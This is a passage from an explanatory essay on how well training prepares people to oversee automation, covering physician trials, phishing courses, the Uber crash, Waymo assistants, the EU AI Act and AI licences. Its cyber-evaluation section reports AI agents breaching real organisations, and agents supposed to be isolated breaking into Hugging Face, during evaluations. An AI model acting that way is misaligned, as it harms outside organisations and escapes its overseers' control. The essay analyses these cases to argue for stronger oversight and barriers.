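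Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who could see only sound advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those exposed to the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, about 7 to 21).

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the result doesn't prove that AI training fails, though people sometimes cite it that way. Without an untrained group, nobody can tell whether untrained physicians would have lost 14 points or 30. The trial does show that physicians were still highly vulnerable after 20 hours of training, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on a two-hour course.

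Physicians kept away from AI would miss out on its benefits. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models, those with access to a model scored about 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 43% for those using conventional resources. The model's advice contained no planted errors, so the result shows what trained physicians gain when the model is mostly right.

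Changing what physicians see when they make a decision may help more than giving them more lectures. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in 2026 with 72 AI-trained physicians, who could all consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

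The lights were based on the average of three other language models' ratings, so the physicians were partly relying on more automation. If all three models make the same mistake, a wrong answer will get a green light, and a physician who has learned to trust green may check even less than before.

Many other evaluations measure only what people know or feel about AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a trial, with 313 Americans, of a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. Those who took the lesson rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group. Their trust in AI fell by 0.43 points, but it also fell by 0.37 in the control group, so the lesson probably explains little of the decline. Neither result shows that people became better at catching wrong answers.

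### What short workplace courses achieve

Most employees will learn about AI risks the way they learn about phishing, the fraudulent emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. They take a yearly online course and perhaps get a reminder when they make a mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested that approach on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health.

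The hospital system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups, then sent its staff simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023, using ten different messages. Employees in the control group who clicked a link saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw training material that was either static or interactive, and either generic or tailored to the email they had fallen for.

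Across all the emails, trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but almost 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once.

On average, the control group clicked on about 14% of messages and the trained groups on about 12%. If an attacker writes to 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% at the control group's rate and 92% at the trained groups' rate. Training with this effect therefore gives little protection to an organisation that a single click can compromise.

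The yearly course did no better. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. Everyone had to take the course, so the study compared recent training with older training, not with no training. But if the course had taught a skill that fades, people who had just taken it should have clicked less often.

One reason is that few people engaged with the material shown after a click. More than half of these sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than 24%. Those who finished interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

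Some courses change behaviour. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues, in which 355 university students and staff received mindfulness training, training in rules for spotting phishing, or neither. The mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and pay attention before acting on a message, reduced susceptibility to phishing more than the rule-based training did.

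Phishing differs from automation bias in that a criminal designs the email to deceive, but in both cases an employee has to interrupt a routine task to question something that looks normal. A compulsory AI course with a quiz at the end is likely to have the same weaknesses as the phishing course, and an employer will not detect them from the completion rate.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator was in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB, the operator's phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

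The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software failed to predict that she would cross its path. By the time it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only lessen the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other, which left the operator as the only remaining protection. Volvo later simulated 20 ways Herzberg might have walked, and its emergency braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of them.

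Uber had selected the operator by checking her age, driving experience and recent traffic violations. Her record met the company's standard, but a driving record doesn't show whether someone can keep watching for hours while a machine drives. Uber's policy was to test operators for drugs before hiring them and at random, yet it never tested her.

The training of Uber's test operator in Tempe was fairly good on paper. The programme lasted three weeks and included a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians stepping into the road. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, then work with a mentor. They learned to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and they knew they weren't allowed to use phones. Afterwards she completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode, and each uneventful trip gave her more reason to expect the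 next to be uneventful too. Uber rewarded her for her performance at the end of 2017.

The operator was alone in the car on the night of the crash, so nobody could notice that she had stopped watching the road. Uber's test cars originally carried two operators, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, while she was still in training, the company gave both jobs to one person so that it could put more cars on the road. A camera in each car recorded the operator, but managers did not check the recordings often, and usually did so after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the crash.

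The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

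More instruction about phones would have added little, because she already knew the rule. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it expanded the training and also put two people back in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The company limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also moved training and operational safety into a separate department, so the people responsible for them no longer reported to the team that wanted the cars tested.

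### Safety drivers and remote assistants

Developers of automated cars still use safety drivers when they test new software or enter a new city. California's testing rules have long required these drivers to complete the developer's training programme and to have a good driving record, including no drink-driving conviction in the previous ten years. Companies commonly add cameras that track the driver's gaze, which can detect when a driver looks away but not when a driver is facing the road and thinking about something else.

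When a company removes the driver from its cars, people supervise them remotely. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, a car that encounters a confusing situation can send a question and video to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car's software keeps driving. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. It said it required the assistants to hold a driving licence and screened them with background checks and drug tests.

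Remote assistants don't have to watch an uneventful road, because the car alerts them when help is needed. But they join in the middle of a situation and have only seconds to understand it. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent an assistant a query about whether a school bus ahead had its warning signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the stopped bus, according to the federal investigators' preliminary report.

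Practice with recorded scenes of school buses might have prevented the assistant's wrong answer. Waymo could also program its cars to wait behind a bus until their own sensors confirm the assistant's answer. Passengers would lose some time, but this would also guard against mistakes by an assistant who is tired or has blurred video. Training assistants cannot prevent errors when a car misjudges a scene with high confidence, because the car then does not request help.

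### Misconfigured cyber evaluations

AI developers also depend on the people who set up their tests. Evaluators measure how well a model can attack computers by giving it tools and having it attack a practice network. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that people had configured wrongly. Some of these evaluations dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

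This resembles the hospital engineer's mistake of pointing her agent at the live network, and training could plausibly prevent some cases. Evaluators can learn to confirm that every target belongs to the exercise, to try the set-up with a harmless program before running a capable model, and to stop the test if an unfamiliar address appears in the logs. A second person could repeat the checks, ideally working from the original plan rather than the first person's completed form.

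Even careful people make mistakes if they repeat a task often enough. Suppose a trained evaluator makes a dangerous mistake in one set-up out of 500. Over 1,000 evaluations, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Suppose the network also blocks every outside connection by default, and that this block fails independently one time in 500. The evaluator and the block would then both have to fail in the same evaluation, and the chance of that happening at least once in 1,000 evaluations is about 0.4%. Training alone would achieve the same result only if evaluators made no more than one mistake in 250,000 set-ups.

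Technical limits matter even more when a model escapes its environment on its own. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better-trained staff might have noticed sooner, but people can't supervise a large number of fast-moving agents by reading everything they do. The staff needed barriers that the agents could not cross and a system that would stop the agents automatically.

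By the end of August, Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. These pauses gave engineers time to strengthen the barriers, but they do not by themselves make evaluators less likely to enter the wrong address.

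### Training duties under the EU AI Act

As first enacted, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them at work, to do their best to ensure that staff who operate AI have sufficient "AI literacy". They had to take account of the staff's experience and the people the system affects. The duty applied from 2 February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage training in AI literacy. Neither version prescribes a syllabus, a number of hours or an exam.

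The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, although the experiments with pilots and physicians suggest that awareness alone won't protect them from it.

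Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because a recruiter who recognises a bad recommendation can't help the applicant if her manager expects her to accept it. The article leaves deployers to decide what counts as competent. A bank could comply by showing staff a one-hour video or by giving them realistic practice on cases where the system is wrong, but only the practice has much evidence behind it.

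An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave employers more time to prepare. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because pairs who watched the same automation together in Skitka and Mosier's study did no better than individuals. The second person should therefore judge the images before learning what the software or the colleague concluded.

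### Training operators of autonomous weapons

The US military's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense revised in January 2023. It requires the armed forces to provide training and procedures that help operators and commanders understand how a weapon's autonomy works and what it can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive sets no pass mark, so the quality of the training depends on the service and the weapon.

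Training can also make automation bias worse. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later reported that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. That trust contributed to the shootdowns, although it has a rationale when operators have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. The operators needed to learn when the software was likely to misidentify an aircraft, and to have enough time and outside information to question it.

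Some evidence suggests that soldiers can be more resistant to bad AI advice than civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public in an identification task. Cadets abandoned their first answer for incorrect AI advice, which the study counted as automation bias, in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public. The cadets were not correspondingly more willing to accept correct advice. The study didn't assign anyone to military training, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who go to West Point.

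### Proposals for an AI user's licence

Some people would go further and require ordinary users to hold a licence. One proposal, modelled on the driving licence, would require anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system to prove their identity, take an online course and pass a test. The whole process would take 5 to 12 hours. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would penalise companies that served unlicensed users. The licence would not expire unless new models made retraining necessary.

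A licence of this kind would set a minimum standard that users could carry from one employer or AI company to another. It would also identify every user, which might deter some misuse. But that deterrence would come from the identity check, which companies can already run without a course. The course would not screen out someone planning extortion, who can learn the syllabus as easily as anyone else.

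For honest users, the licence's value depends on whether the course changes what they do. The evidence from physicians and phishing training gives little reason to expect that a few hours of online instruction would change much. A driving test is better evidence of skill because the candidate has to drive. A comparable AI test would give a recruiter a pile of applications with an AI's recommendations, some of them wrong in realistic ways, and count how many of the errors she caught. Her score would be weak evidence of whether she could supervise a coding agent.

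Another problem is that the proposal suggests using the EU's high-risk category to define advanced systems. That category mostly depends on what a system is for, so a modest program that ranks job applicants would require a licence, while a far more capable general chatbot might not. Defining the category by capability would bring in the chatbot's users, most of whom want help with emails or homework. If 100 million people each took a five-hour course, they would spend 500 million hours, or about 250,000 years of full-time work.

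A licensing requirement would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, because people can run them without going through a company that could ask for a licence. The requirement would mostly burden law-abiding people, and those with little money, time or schooling would find it hardest to qualify. Professional licences have sometimes protected incumbents more than the public, and an AI licence could do the same if established firms helped to write the test.

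A narrower licence is easier to defend. Governments could require one only for the few jobs in which a supervisor's mistake could hurt many people, such as testing automated vehicles on public roads or running cyber evaluations of the most capable models. The test would use the actual system and include failures that candidates had not seen before, and the licence would expire when the software changed substantially. Examiners would have far fewer people to test, and governments could require employers to record the failures that licence holders missed at work, so that examiners could check whether the test predicted how well people did the job.
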